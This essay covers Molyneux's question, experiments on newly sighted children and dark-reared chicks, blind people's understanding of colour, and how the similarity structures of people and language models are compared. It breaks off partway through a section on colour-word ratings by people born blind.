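# Do different senses make different concepts? Molyneux's question, blindness and machine representations

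## What it would mean for a machine to represent the world differently

People learn about the world through their senses and from what other people tell them. Many artificial systems have fewer sources. A language model may have learned from text alone, an image model from photographs, and a chemistry model from lists of atoms and bonds. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have asked whether a person who lacks a sense has different ideas from other people or only fewer of them. Psychologists later studied this question in blind people, and machine learning researchers now ask it about neural networks.

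A sighted person, a person blind from birth and a text-only model (a language model trained without images, sound or other sensory data) can all say that ripe tomatoes are red, and can all place red nearer to pink than to green. Only the sighted person has seen the colour, which is why the senses seem to matter. One view is that the other two have the word without the idea, which is roughly what John Locke concluded about a blind man who likened scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. Another is that a word gets its meaning from its links to other words and to public objects, in which case the blind speaker may lack very little. Choosing between these views requires specifying in what respect the three are supposed to differ.

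A representation is an internal state of a person or machine that carries information about something and that the person or machine uses in thinking or acting. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age that a forester can read, but as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, nothing in the tree uses it, so the rings represent nothing to the tree. A sensory modality is a kind of input channel, such as sight or touch. By extension, a machine's modalities are the kinds of data it takes in, such as text or images. Reference is what a word or representation is about, as opposed to how someone conceives of it. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. Grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about. Philosophers disagree over what makes this connection, and Egan's *How to think about mental content*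 mentions causal relations and evolutionary function as candidates. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could acquire such a connection from other symbols alone.

### Four ways to differ

Two systems differ in information when one can draw a distinction that the other cannot. For example, a person with red-green colour blindness may see no difference between two patches that most people easily tell apart. More input helps only if it carries the missing distinction. No one could learn which apples were green from black-and-white photographs, however many they saw.

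Two representations differ in organisation when they group the same items differently. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a car and its caption. In the image model, the picture's nearest neighbour is another car in the same pose, while in the language model, the caption's nearest neighbour is a caption about the same make of car, in any pose. Neither match is wrong, but the difference in organisation is hard to separate from a difference in information, because the caption may not mention the pose. Representations with the same information can still be organised differently, just as two librarians who know the same facts about every book can shelve the books differently, one by subject and the other by date.

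A difference in reference is a difference in what words are about. "Robin" means a small bird with an orange-red breast in England and a larger thrush in the United States. An English and an American speaker could discuss robins singing in the garden without noticing at first that they meant different birds. The corresponding worry about a text-only model is that its "red" might be about the colour, about the word and the words that appear near it, or about nothing.

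That leaves experience, or what it is like to be the system. Locke has an example of this too, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* discusses at length. Suppose a violet produces in one man the experience that a marigold produces in another, and vice versa. Both men call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and they sort flowers the same way. A more drastic possibility is that being a given system is like nothing at all, as most people assume is true of a pocket calculator.

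Not all of these differences are radical. A missing distinction usually isn't, because everyone misses some, and a person who confuses two greens can still think about green. To differ radically in this way, a system would have to miss nearly every distinction that another system draws. Two systems organise the world in radically different ways when what one learns about its categories cannot be restated in the other's. A difference in reference is radical once it is general. If none of a machine's words were about what human words are about, its agreement with people in conversation would be an accidental match in wording. Having no experience at all would be the largest possible difference in what it is like to be a system, but it would not by itself show that the system represented a different world or arranged the same world differently.

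Any of these four differences can occur without the others. The colour-blind speaker has less information but still uses the word "red" to refer to the same colour and the same traffic light. Locke's two men differ only in experience. So evidence about one kind of difference is not automatically evidence about the others. Most of what researchers can measure concerns information and organisation.

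### Comparing two tables of distances

A brain and a language model can be compared even though their parts don't correspond in any obvious way, using a method described in *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013). For each system, researchers measure how far apart its states are for every pair of items and put the distances in a table. They then compare the tables, so they don't have to decide which neuron corresponds to which unit of the network.

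Such a table records the system's similarity structure, meaning which items it treats as close together and which as far apart. The distances can come from ratings or brain activity in people, and usually come from embeddings in models. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, sentence or image, treated as a point in space. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, give the example of "cat", which lies near "kitten" and far from "truck". They add that the position of "cat" means nothing on its own. If the same model is trained twice from different random starting points, "cat" will land in two different places, but its relations to the other words will be nearly the same, so the relations are what should be compared.

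In this example with invented numbers, a sighted person rates how different each pair of four colours looks, on a scale from 0 to 10. We measure the distances between a text-only model's embeddings of the four colour words, which are on a different scale.

| Pair | Person's rating | Rank | Model's distance | Rank | Model's distance × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.0 |
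| orange–yellow | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | 3 | 4.8 |
| red–yellow | 5 | 3 | 0.22 | 2 | 4.4 |
| red–blue | 8 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 8.0 |
| yellow–blue | 9 | 5 | 0.46 | 5 | 9.2 |
| orange–blue | 10 | 6 | 0.50 | 6 | 10.0 |

The units don't matter in a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, from closest to furthest. The two orders agree except that orange–yellow and red–yellow are swapped, so two of the six pairs are off by one rank. The standard formula (Spearman's) is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each pair and n is the number of pairs. This gives 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. Identical orders would give 1, and unrelated orders about 0.

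This calculation assumed that the person's red corresponds to the model's red. Unsupervised matching doesn't need that assumption, because it pairs the items of two systems using only the similarities within each system. If we remove the colour names from the model's table, there are 24 ways to pair its four colours with the person's. For each pairing, we put the two tables on the same scale (hence the last column), subtract each distance from its counterpart, square the differences and add them up. The correct pairing has the lowest total, 1.04, so we can recover the names by choosing the pairing with the lowest total. The best wrong pairing, which swaps red and orange, totals 8.24. Any pairing that mismatches blue totals more than 30, because blue is the only colour far from all the others.

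The pairing that exchanges red and orange still has a rank correlation of 0.77, so a fairly high correlation can occur even when the pairing is wrong. This also happens with real data. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) tested 93 colours. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment is a method for finding a good pairing when there are far too many to try one by one. Ratings by people with typical colour vision correlated at 0.71 with distances in LAB, a standard mathematical colour space, yet the method paired only 4.3% of the colours correctly, where guessing would get about 1%. For OpenAI's model GPT-4, which received the colours as written codes, the correlation was only a little higher, at 0.77, but the method paired 91.4% correctly.

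A missing distinction can have the same effect. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, compared groups of people with typical colour vision and groups of colour-blind people on the same 93 colours. In the example they report, the two tables correlated at 0.66. But matching across the two populations succeeded for an average of 3.8% of colours, compared with more than half when both groups came from the same population. Reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind participants' structure, and that alone was probably enough to disrupt the matching of the other colours.

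### Why symmetry allows wrong pairings

Suppose the four colours are instead red, yellow, green and blue, and both systems place them in that order at the corners of a square. Neighbours are 7 apart and opposites 10. A quarter turn moves red to yellow's corner, yellow to green's, green to blue's and blue to red's, but every distance stays the same. The distances also stay the same if the square is flipped so that red and green swap places while yellow and blue stay put. Eight of the 24 pairings now fit perfectly, but only one is right, and the distances in the two tables are not enough to identify it.

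Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove the general result. Let D be a table of distances and σ a relabelling of its items. If D(σ(i), σ(j)) = D(i, j) for every pair i and j, then applying σ before any pairing leaves the total mismatch unchanged, so no amount of computing can distinguish the right answer from its relabelled copies. In their simulations, searching 64 times as much made almost no difference to the results for a ring of nine evenly spaced hues. Adding more hues to the ring, up to 72, left the symmetry intact, but varying the colours' vividness and lightness broke it. For 93 representations from image-processing networks, they also matched one half of a model's internal units against the other half, where the right answer is known. With the evenly spaced hues, 75% of the pairings were badly wrong, compared with 2% for nine colours that the researchers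 had picked for their irregularity.

Human colour experience is less regular than a square or a ring. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid reds and blues, and people can tell apart more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person whose colours had been rotated halfway round the colour circle would reveal the swap by judging vivid "blues" lighter than vivid "yellows". This rules out the simplest version of Locke's story for otherwise normal human beings. An undetectable swap might still be possible in other creatures whose colour space has the required symmetry, though some philosophers argue that no possible colour space could have it.

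A failure to match two systems' structures may mean that the systems organise things differently, that the experimenter picked a bad set of items, or that the ratings were noisy. Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose structures do not map onto one another must have different experiences. They may well be right, but a failed match supports their conjecture only after researchers have ruled out bad items and noisy ratings.

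A success has a different limitation, because the table shows information and organisation but not reference or experience. It shows information because a lost distinction appears as a distance near zero. But the person's ratings in the example above could equally be the distances in miles between four villages, and a table of villages that matched them perfectly would not be about colour. As for experience, Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience, and they decline to infer from GPT-4's success that language models have colour experiences. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen agrees with them about language models but also objects to inferring shared experience from shared structure among people.

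### Uexküll's Umwelt

The method also needs a list of items to which both systems respond, and two creatures with very different senses may share few such items. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the world as a creature's senses and needs present it. His best-known example, in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), is the tick. The female has no eyes, so the colours of the meadow play no part in her behaviour. She climbs a twig, guided by her skin's sensitivity to light, and waits. She drops when she smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin of mammals. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot and drinks, and she will drink any liquid of the right temperature.

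In a passage from the later translation of his book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll sets aside how the acid smells to the tick and records only that it has significance for her. Taken that way, an Umwelt consists of the distinctions a creature draws and what it does with them, though his invitation elsewhere in the book to imagine the world as it appears to the animal sounds like a claim about experience. This reading also leaves open whether the tick's state is about the acid or the mammal. Koepke and colleagues apply the word to machines, describing image models and text models as having overlapping Umwelten, with the same broad categories but a different arrangement of the detail inside each.

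## Molyneux's question: would a blind person who gained sight know a cube from a sphere?

We perceive colour only by sight and warmth only by touch, but we perceive shape by both, so shape is a good test of whether two senses organise the same information in the same way. William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician who worked on optics, put a version of this question to John Locke in a letter of 7 July 1688. Molyneux's wife had lost her sight in the first year of their marriage. He imagined a man, blind from birth, who had learned by touch to tell a globe from a cube of about the same size. He asked whether the man, if he gained his sight and saw the globe and cube on a table, could tell which was which before touching them.

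The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* traces the letter to a French abstract of Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In the abstract, Locke separated ideas that come through one sense, such as colour, from ideas that come through several, such as shape, and said that a blind person has no idea of colour. Molyneux wanted to know whether such a person would also lack a visual idea of shape. Locke never answered the letter. In March 1693 Molyneux sent a simpler version, which no longer asked whether the man could tell by sight that something was out of reach. Locke was delighted with it and printed the question in the second edition of the *Essay* in 1694.

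### The arguments for yes and no

Molyneux thought the man would fail because he knows how a cube feels but has not yet learned from experience that what feels a certain way must look a certain way, or that a corner that pressed unevenly into his hand will look like a corner. Locke agreed, but claimed only that the man could not tell "with certainty" and "at first sight". Both qualifications matter for the experiments, because neither a lucky guess nor a success a week later would refute Locke.

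This answer seems to conflict with Locke's view that we perceive shape through both senses. If sight and touch give us the same idea of shape, it is hard to see why the man would fail to recognise it. J. L. Mackie's solution is that Locke counted only flat shape as common to the two senses. On this reading, the man would still have to learn that a certain pattern of light and shade indicates a solid globe.

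In *An Essay towards a new Theory of Vision* (1709), Berkeley argued that seen shape and felt shape differ in kind. The blind man already knows that a cube has square faces and a globe doesn't. If a seen square and a felt square were the same kind of thing, he would know the cube as soon as he saw it, and Molyneux and Locke would be wrong. Berkeley also offered readers a test, which is to imagine joining two lines to make one longer line. This is easy with a red line and a blue line, but Berkeley couldn't do it with a line he saw and a line he felt, so he concluded that the two are not lengths of the same sort.

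Berkeley held that a seen square is a sign of a felt square, much as the written word "square" is, and that we learn from experience what it is a sign of. He thought the newly sighted man would not understand the question, because he has only used "cube" for things he has touched. But the comparison with words is strained. Seen and felt squares both have four corners, while the six letters of the word don't correspond to parts of a square. Berkeley partly admitted this later in the book, when he said that a visible square is better suited than a visible circle to stand for a tangible square, because its distinct parts can mark the distinct parts of the tangible one.

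Leibniz answered yes, provided the man is told that the things in front of him are the globe and the cube, and has time to think. *Leibniz and the Molyneux Problem* (Ehli, 2020) sets out his reasoning. A cube has eight points that stand out from the rest of its surface, while the surface of a globe is the same everywhere. The man knows this from touch, so if he can see that one of the two things has points that stand out, he can work out that it is the cube. To support this, Leibniz argued that a blind man can learn geometry by touch and a paralysed man can learn it by sight, and that their two geometries must agree, although they have "no images in common". He concluded that both must rest on ideas that belong to neither sense.

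Ehli finds the argument from geometry puzzling, because Leibniz never explains why a man who could not recognise a cube by sight should have been unable to learn geometry by touch. Ehli also warns against a shortcut. One might say that the man simply matches the thing that looks uniform with the thing that feels uniform, but whether looking uniform and feeling uniform go together is what Molyneux was asking. Counting seems to avoid the problem. Nobody has to assume that a seen corner resembles a felt one in order to notice that one object has several of something and the other has none. (From any one side the man can see at most seven of the eight corners, but seven is still not zero.)

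Leibniz's man has to do unsupervised matching, the method described in the previous section, on a very small scale. The distance between the two objects doesn't help him, because it stays the same if he swaps their names. He can match them by the structure inside each object instead. He could not work out which seen corner was which felt corner, because a cube can be turned in 24 ways that leave it looking the same, but he doesn't need to match corners to answer Molyneux's question.

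Leibniz remarked that he was closer to Locke than he seemed. Locke had asked what the newly sighted person could tell at first sight, while Leibniz allowed the person time and a hint. Ehli borrows Janet Levin's distinction between recognition that takes no time and recognition that takes no inference. Leibniz required neither, so he would have accepted a correct answer reached after a minute's thought.

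Denis Diderot, in his *Letter on the Blind* (1749), thought the answer depended on who was looking. He expected the eye to need time and practice before it saw anything distinctly. After that, a person with no training might hesitate, but a geometer would not. His example was Nicholas Saunderson, a blind professor of mathematics at Cambridge who worked out figures with pins and threads on a board. Diderot thought Saunderson would recognise a square as the figure at whose corners he could set his pins.

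In the twentieth century, the philosopher Gareth Evans shifted attention from ideas to behaviour. To hear a sound as coming from the left is partly to be ready to turn or reach to the left, and the same is true of feeling a touch or seeing a light there. According to Evans, the senses therefore place things in a single space, described in terms such as "up", "forward" and "left" that get their meaning from what the perceiver's body can do. A square's four corners lie in four directions from the body whether the square is felt or seen. Schwenkler, in *Do things look the way they feel?* (2013), quotes Evans's conclusion that a spatial concept gained through one sense "must generalize to the other".

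Evans also noticed that an experiment could more easily count against his view than support it. The man might pass the test only because some fixed wiring between two different representations makes him think of a felt square whenever he sees a square. He would then pass without having a single space shared by sight and touch. But if he saw the shapes clearly, had time to reflect and still failed, Evans's view would be hard to defend.

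These views bear on whether the senses share a format, meaning a way of laying out information. A score and a recording can carry the same melody in different formats. Evans thought that sight and touch share a format for space. Leibniz held that their images differ but that reason finds the same geometry in both. Berkeley thought that the images have nothing in common until experience links them. Molyneux and Locke said only that the link must be learned, which could be true whether the senses use one format or two.

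Schwenkler (2015), in a commentary on *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, agrees with that paper that it is a mistake to assume that people who believe in innate ideas will answer yes and people who believe in learning will answer no. Someone could hold that we are born with the concept of a cube and still answer no, because sight and touch each have their own code. Only a theory on which sight and touch share an unlearned code for space must predict a yes.

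### Cheselden's patient

The London surgeon William Cheselden published the first experimental report in 1728. His patient was a thirteen-year-old boy whose cataracts he had couched, pushing the clouded lenses aside with a needle. At first the boy thought that everything he saw was touching his eyes, as the things he felt touched his skin. He did not know the shape of anything, and people had to tell him what he was looking at even when he knew the thing well by touch. He kept forgetting which was the cat and which was the dog. Once, ashamed to ask again, he caught the cat, which he knew by feel, looked at her hard and told her that he would know her next time.

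Berkeley took Cheselden's report as confirmation of his theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Voltaire, Diderot, Condillac and Thomas Reid were among those who thought the observations ambiguous, because the newly sighted need time to recover from surgery, or need touch or geometry to identify shapes correctly. *An Account of Some Observations Made by a Young Gentleman* describes the boy in its title as someone who "was born blind, or lost his Sight so early" that he remembered nothing of it, and begins by explaining that people with ripe cataracts are not completely blind. Cheselden also did not test the boy with a globe and a cube. The boy was looking through an injured eye with no working lens, so he may have seen little but a blur.

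The Ophthalmologist identifies the boy as Daniel Dolins, whose father Berkeley already knew and had put on a committee to receive funds for a college in Bermuda. Berkeley's book had come out eighteen years before the operation, and the family may well have known what he expected, though this doesn't show that anyone coached the boy.

Later surgeons reported conflicting cases. In 1841 Dr Franz showed a globe and a cube to a teenage patient several days after treatment. The boy called them a disc and a "quadrangular figure", so he seems to have seen the flat outlines but not the solids. In 1903 Dr Ramsay described a man of thirty who could tell a ball from a brick soon after a cataract operation, moving his fingers as though "trying to feel them in imagination". We can learn little from comparing these cases, because the patients had different kinds of blindness and the surgeons tested them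 at different times after treatment.

### Five children in India

A fair test needs someone who was born blind, can be cured by surgery, is old enough to follow instructions and has not yet had time to learn to link sight with touch. Such people are very rare in rich countries, where surgeons usually treat curable blindness in infancy. In India, Project Prakash finds and treats children who missed this early treatment, and studies how their vision develops. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues recruited five of its patients, aged 8 to 17, and published the results in 2011. Four had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes and the fifth with clouded corneas. Before treatment, all five could tell light from dark and two could tell where a bright light was coming from, but none could make out shapes.

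The researchers used 20 pairs of shapes from a children's building set. Each child felt or saw one shape, then had to pick it out of a pair. The children's new eyesight was at least fourteen times coarser than normal vision, so the researchers chose large shapes and set them on a plain white background. They tested every child within 48 hours of treatment to the first eye.

| First shape | Pair to choose from | Average correct |
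|---|---|---|
| Felt | Felt | 98% |
| Seen | Seen | 92% |
| Felt | Seen | 58% |

No child was reliably better than chance (50%) at picking out by sight a shape they had just felt. If all five children were tested on all 20 pairs, they got 58 out of 100 right, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in fifteen. So the experiment doesn't rule out a weak transfer from touch to sight, but any transfer was far weaker than the children's ability to match shapes within one sense.

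The researchers were able to retest three of the children, using similar new shapes and no training in between. All three now did well, averaging about 80%. One child was retested five days after the first test, another after a week, and the third after more than four months, though later accounts often say that the improvement took five days. The researchers concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question was probably no, and that the link between sight and touch forms quickly once a person has both.

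### Could the children see shapes at all?

Schwenkler argued in 2012, and in more detail the following year, that the experiment failed to test the question. A child can match a seen object with the same object seen again from the same side by using only rough cues such as colour, shadow and outline, which also let us tell two distant objects apart without making out what they are. To match it with a felt object, the child must see its shape. Sinha's group had itself shown that this is hard for the newly sighted. Between two weeks and three months after surgery, three patients looked at pictures of shaded cubes and pyramids and reported several objects in each, one for every facet. If the five children saw a building block as several separate patches, they had no seen shape to compare with the felt one, and their failure reflects their eyesight and isn't evidence about a link between sight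 and touch.

The strongest evidence against this comes from the retests. Held and colleagues point out that the ability to see a set of patches as one solid object develops over months, whereas two of the children learned to match within a week. They suspect that the children matched flat features that can be both seen and felt, such as corners, edges and curves. If so, the children didn't need to see solid shape to succeed, and being unable to see it can't be the whole reason they failed the first time. Schwenkler could reply that the children's ability to pick out edges may also have improved in those few days. The published retests can't settle this because they cover only the task from touch to sight.

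Schwenkler proposed to remedy this by making the objects move, or letting the children move around them. Motion seems to help. A patient known as MM, who lost his sight at the age of three and regained it some forty years later, described a line drawing of a cube as "a square with lines", but saw a cube at once when the drawing appeared to rotate in depth. The philosopher Kevin Connolly doubted that people could use such depth cues straight after surgery. He preferred Schwenkler's other suggestion, that the children feel raised outlines of flat shapes and then look at drawings of them. Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically*, replied that although newly sighted people find flat shapes easier to see than solid ones, most blind children make many mistakes when feeling raised outlines, even of circles and squares, and would need a lot of practice before the operation.

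Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, raises a more general worry, which goes back to Leibniz, that simpler shapes make it easier to get the right answer by reasoning. A child who sees four unconnected corners can infer that they belong with the felt square rather than the felt circle, even if squares look nothing like they feel. Two years after his operation, MM said of his progress, "What is the same is that I am still guessing." Clarke suggests looking for signs that distinguish recognition from reasoning, such as speed.

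Clarke's worry is serious if the experiment is meant to test whether a square gives us the same experience through sight and touch. But if it is meant to test whether the two senses organise shapes similarly enough for a person to translate between them, a person who succeeded by reasoning would still show that they do.

*Newly sighted perceivers and the relation between sight and touch* suggests another test, which is to show the children a large square made of little curves and a large circle made of little straight lines, and ask which is more like an ordinary square. Someone who sees only local features would tend to choose the circle. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that even a perfect experiment on the newly sighted would tell us about everyone else, which is that years without sight also alter how people perceive shape by touch. For example, blindfolded sighted people recognise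 a triangle by touch faster when it is in its usual position, with its base horizontal, while people blind from birth are equally fast whichever way it is turned. The sighted group seem to rely on an orientation they learned through sight when they recognise the triangle by touch.

### Two children in Ethiopia

In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested eight children at a hospital in Ethiopia four to six days after their operations. Only two of them, boys of 11 and 13, had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Each boy felt a wooden block inside an opaque bag and pointed to the matching shape out of two in front of him. Both boys got 9 out of 10, a score that someone guessing would match or beat about once in a hundred attempts. They did well with both solid blocks and flat pictures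 on a screen.

Neither boy could yet combine the images from his two eyes to see depth. The researchers tested this by having the boys look at beads along a string held to the nose, and by showing each eye a different picture. People with normal vision see the two pictures alternate, but these boys did not. So matching a felt block with a seen one doesn't require two-eyed depth perception, which weakens the simplest form of Schwenkler's objection. It doesn't rule the objection out, because shading, perspective and movement also give information about depth, and the boys were already susceptible to a perspective illusion in which converging lines make one bar look longer than another.

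In another task, the same two boys looked at sets of six figures and picked the one that lacked a geometrical property the others shared, such as a right angle. They were correct 53% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Two children of about their age, who had seen normally until an injury a few weeks earlier, scored 38%. If the result is sound, the boys had learned some geometry without sight and could apply it to what they saw within days, which is close to what Leibniz predicted.

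But the numbers are tiny, and these boys may not have been as blind as the children in India. Before surgery both could see at least the movement of a hand, and afterwards one had normal sharpness in his left eye. The researchers had to rely on parents' accounts of the children's history. A third boy, blind from birth in only one eye, got 6 out of 10 on the matching task, although he had seen and handled objects all his life. He may have used only the newly treated eye, but ten trials are also too few to establish much.

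The researchers don't dispute the earlier finding that the link takes time to appear, but they disagree about what it means. They think children who connect sight and touch within days must be uncovering a connection that was already there, and they cite another child who did so in under two days. But nobody tested the two boys in the first hours after surgery, so their scores are equally consistent with fast learning.

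### Babies and chicks

If long blindness damages the visual system, one could instead test creatures that can see well but haven't had time to learn how sight and touch correspond. Adam Smith concluded from the behaviour of newly hatched chicks and newborn foals that Berkeley was wrong. In the 1970s psychologists began to test human infants. In one well-known experiment, infants sucked on a dummy of a certain shape without seeing it and then, when shown two objects, looked longer at the one with that shape. In another, newborns held an object in the right hand and then looked longer at an object of a different shape.

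Success meant looking at the familiar shape in one experiment and at the new shape in the other, which is a little awkward, although infants do switch between the two preferences. A later attempt to repeat the dummy experiment also had problems. Even a baby a few hours old has had some chance to see and touch things at the same time.

*First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) removed that last doubt. The researchers hatched chicks in complete darkness, in compartments that each held either two smooth wooden cubes or two cubes with metal bolts sticking out of the sides. Young chicks imprint on, or become attached to, whatever they grow up with, and in the dark these chicks could learn about the cubes only by touch. Infrared video of a similar group showed that the chicks spent well over half their time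 in contact with the cubes. After at least 24 hours, the researchers put each chick in a lit arena, the first light it had ever seen, with a smooth cube in one corner and a bumpy one in another, both behind mesh.

Of the 103 chicks, 72 went near one of the objects within six minutes. Chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61% of their time near the objects beside the smooth one, compared with 45% for those raised with bumpy cubes. The difference was already present in the first minute. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Most of it comes from the smooth group, because 45% is too close to an even split to show that the bumpy group had a preference.

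The paper's title goes further than this. Both objects were cubes, so no chick had to tell a cube from another shape. The cubes differed in whether their sides had lumps, and an animal could match a lumpy feel with a cluttered look without representing overall shape. Clarke had pointed out the same possibility for the children in India, who might have matched a block that felt full of edges with a patch that looked busy. A chick that had lived with a plain ball in the dark and then chose a plain ball over a plain cube would be much closer to Molyneux's man.

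Chicks may also be a poor guide to people. A chick can see, balance and walk when it hatches, and its sense of touch is largely complete by then. A human baby sees poorly for months, and its hands and arms keep growing for years. Held and colleagues suggest that a learned link between touch and sight may suit humans better, because it can be adjusted as the body changes. But the chicks are a counterexample to the claim that no animal can connect touch with sight before it has experienced both. Evans's caution still applies, because fixed wiring between two different formats would produce the same behaviour as a single shared format.

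### What a few days could teach

The children in India did well on shapes they had not met before, so they had not just memorised pairs. What they had learned applied to new shapes, at least ones like building blocks. A follower of Berkeley might say that they had learned which look goes with a felt corner and which with a felt edge, and that they recognised a new shape as a new combination of these parts. But they also needed to know how the parts were arranged, which meant treating corners that looked close together as corners that would feel close together. Either they could do this from the start, or they learned it within days along with everything else.

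In Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*, the neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone says the change is too quick for the brain to have rewired itself much, and that the children are "not starting from zero". That seems right, but it leaves open what they start with. It could be one format for space, shared by sight and touch, that poor eyesight hides for the first few days. Or it could be two formats similar enough in structure that a little experience lines them up. Philosophers have the same argument about how quickly people learn to use devices that turn pictures into sounds or touches, which a later section covers.

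On either account, the gap between the children's two senses was not radical. Touch and sight both referred to the same blocks, and each provided enough information to tell them apart. The children had trouble connecting what they felt with what they saw, but this did not last in the three who were retested. The tests don't show whether a square came to look the way it feels.

The children had a large advantage during those days, because they could see and touch the same object at the same time. When they looked at a cup while picking it up, they could learn which sight went with which touch. Held and colleagues wondered whether the link could form without that help, in someone who only ever saw things out of reach and only ever felt things in the dark. Raising a child that way would be unethical, but researchers have tried something similar with image models and text models.

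## What people born blind know about colour

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke tells of a studious blind man who had long tried to understand the names of colours with the help of books and friends. One day the man said he now knew what scarlet was. When a friend asked him to explain, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke thought the man was bound to fail because a definition can only convey an idea by combining simpler ideas that the listener already has. Someone who has seen colours but never a rainbow can learn what a rainbow is from a description of its shape, its position and the order of its colours. The idea of scarlet has no simpler parts, so Locke concluded that the only way to get it is to see something scarlet.

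David Hume generalised this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). His copy principle, as philosophers now call it, says that every simple idea is a copy of an impression, Hume's word for a sensation or feeling that someone is actually having. He cited as evidence blind people, who he assumed had no ideas of colour. Then he gave a counterexample, in which a man who has seen every shade of blue except one is shown all the others, arranged from darkest to lightest. Hume thought the man would notice a bigger jump where the missing shade belongs, and could also imagine that shade. He decided that the case was too unusual to justify changing the principle.

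He may have dismissed it too quickly. People can identify the missing shade by its place among the others, and they can describe that place in words. Someone born blind could learn that scarlet lies between crimson and orange. They couldn't use those neighbours to imagine scarlet, because they haven't seen those either. So one can agree with Locke that the blind man didn't know what scarlet looks like and still doubt that the word meant nothing to him.

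Many blind people know which colours are similar. *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, in The American Scholar, recounts how Gloria Marmor gave blind adults 36 cards in 1978, each with a pair of colour words such as green and gold, and had them rank the pairs by similarity. In BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who’ve never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019), the neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza says that blind people know orange is more like yellow and red than like green or blue. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) reports that researchers can use similarity judgements to draw a map of colours that resembles the colour wheel, but only for some blind people. A person could also memorise the wheel without knowing anything else about colour.

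### Bananas, polar bears and invented gems

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested whether blind people's knowledge goes deeper. They studied 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults. Barratt (2021) describes the tasks in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. In one, participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects and judged whether two objects of the same kind were likely to share a colour. Some objects were natural, such as strawberries, and others were artefacts, meaning things people make. Colour has a purpose on some artefacts, such as stop signs, but usually not on others, such as books.

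Only half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But the two groups agreed about which kinds of things have a consistent colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

Locke also thought a blind person could hear that marigolds are yellow and mistakenly suppose that "yellow" names how they feel. The blind participants' answers are evidence that they did not make this mistake. Two cars feel much the same, so anyone who took colour for a texture should expect them to match in colour, but the participants thought two cars were less likely to match than two stop signs.

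In another task, the researchers asked why things have the colours they do. Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021) reports that all the sighted participants said polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few of the blind participants said they are black to absorb heat and keep warm. Those participants had the colour wrong, but they knew that dark surfaces warm up more than pale ones and that an animal's colour can help it survive. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and about a quarter cited visibility. For natural objects, about a third of each group said only that it just is that way, so the sighted participants' understanding wasn't always very deep either.

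The researchers also asked about invented objects. Participants imagined exploring a remote island whose people have their own tools and customs, and finding a spiky green gem or a small yellow gadget. They then judged how likely the next one was to be the same colour. The blind and sighted groups gave the same judgements, so they weren't just recalling facts about particular objects. However, "gem" and "gadget" are familiar words, so participants would have known what kind of thing to expect.

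People born blind can learn why things are coloured without learning that bananas are yellow. One reason is that sighted people seldom say what everyone can see. They are more likely to mention that a banana is green or brown, because those colours are less expected. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, make a similar point about the typical colours of animals. Another reason is that blind people have little use for many such facts. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, suggest that blind people know the colours of fruit better than those of animals because a fruit's colour shows whether it is ripe.

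The evidence on fruit is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, which doesn't fit well with the banana result. But *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* notes that those participants didn't use colour when sorting fruits and vegetables into groups. Blind and sighted participants had much of the same information but organised it differently, because a sighted person notices a tomato's colour every time they pick one up, while a blind person who knows that tomatoes are red has no particular reason to put them with strawberries.

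### Nine colours on seventeen scales

Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis asked about the colours themselves in a study published in 2021. They recruited 12 New Zealanders who had been blind from birth, with no remaining vision, and 20 with normal colour vision. Each participant rated nine colour words on 17 seven-point scales between opposites, such as cold and hot, calm and angry, or unripe and ripe. Each person gave 153 ratings, many of them about things few people have ever been taught, such as how selfless brown is.

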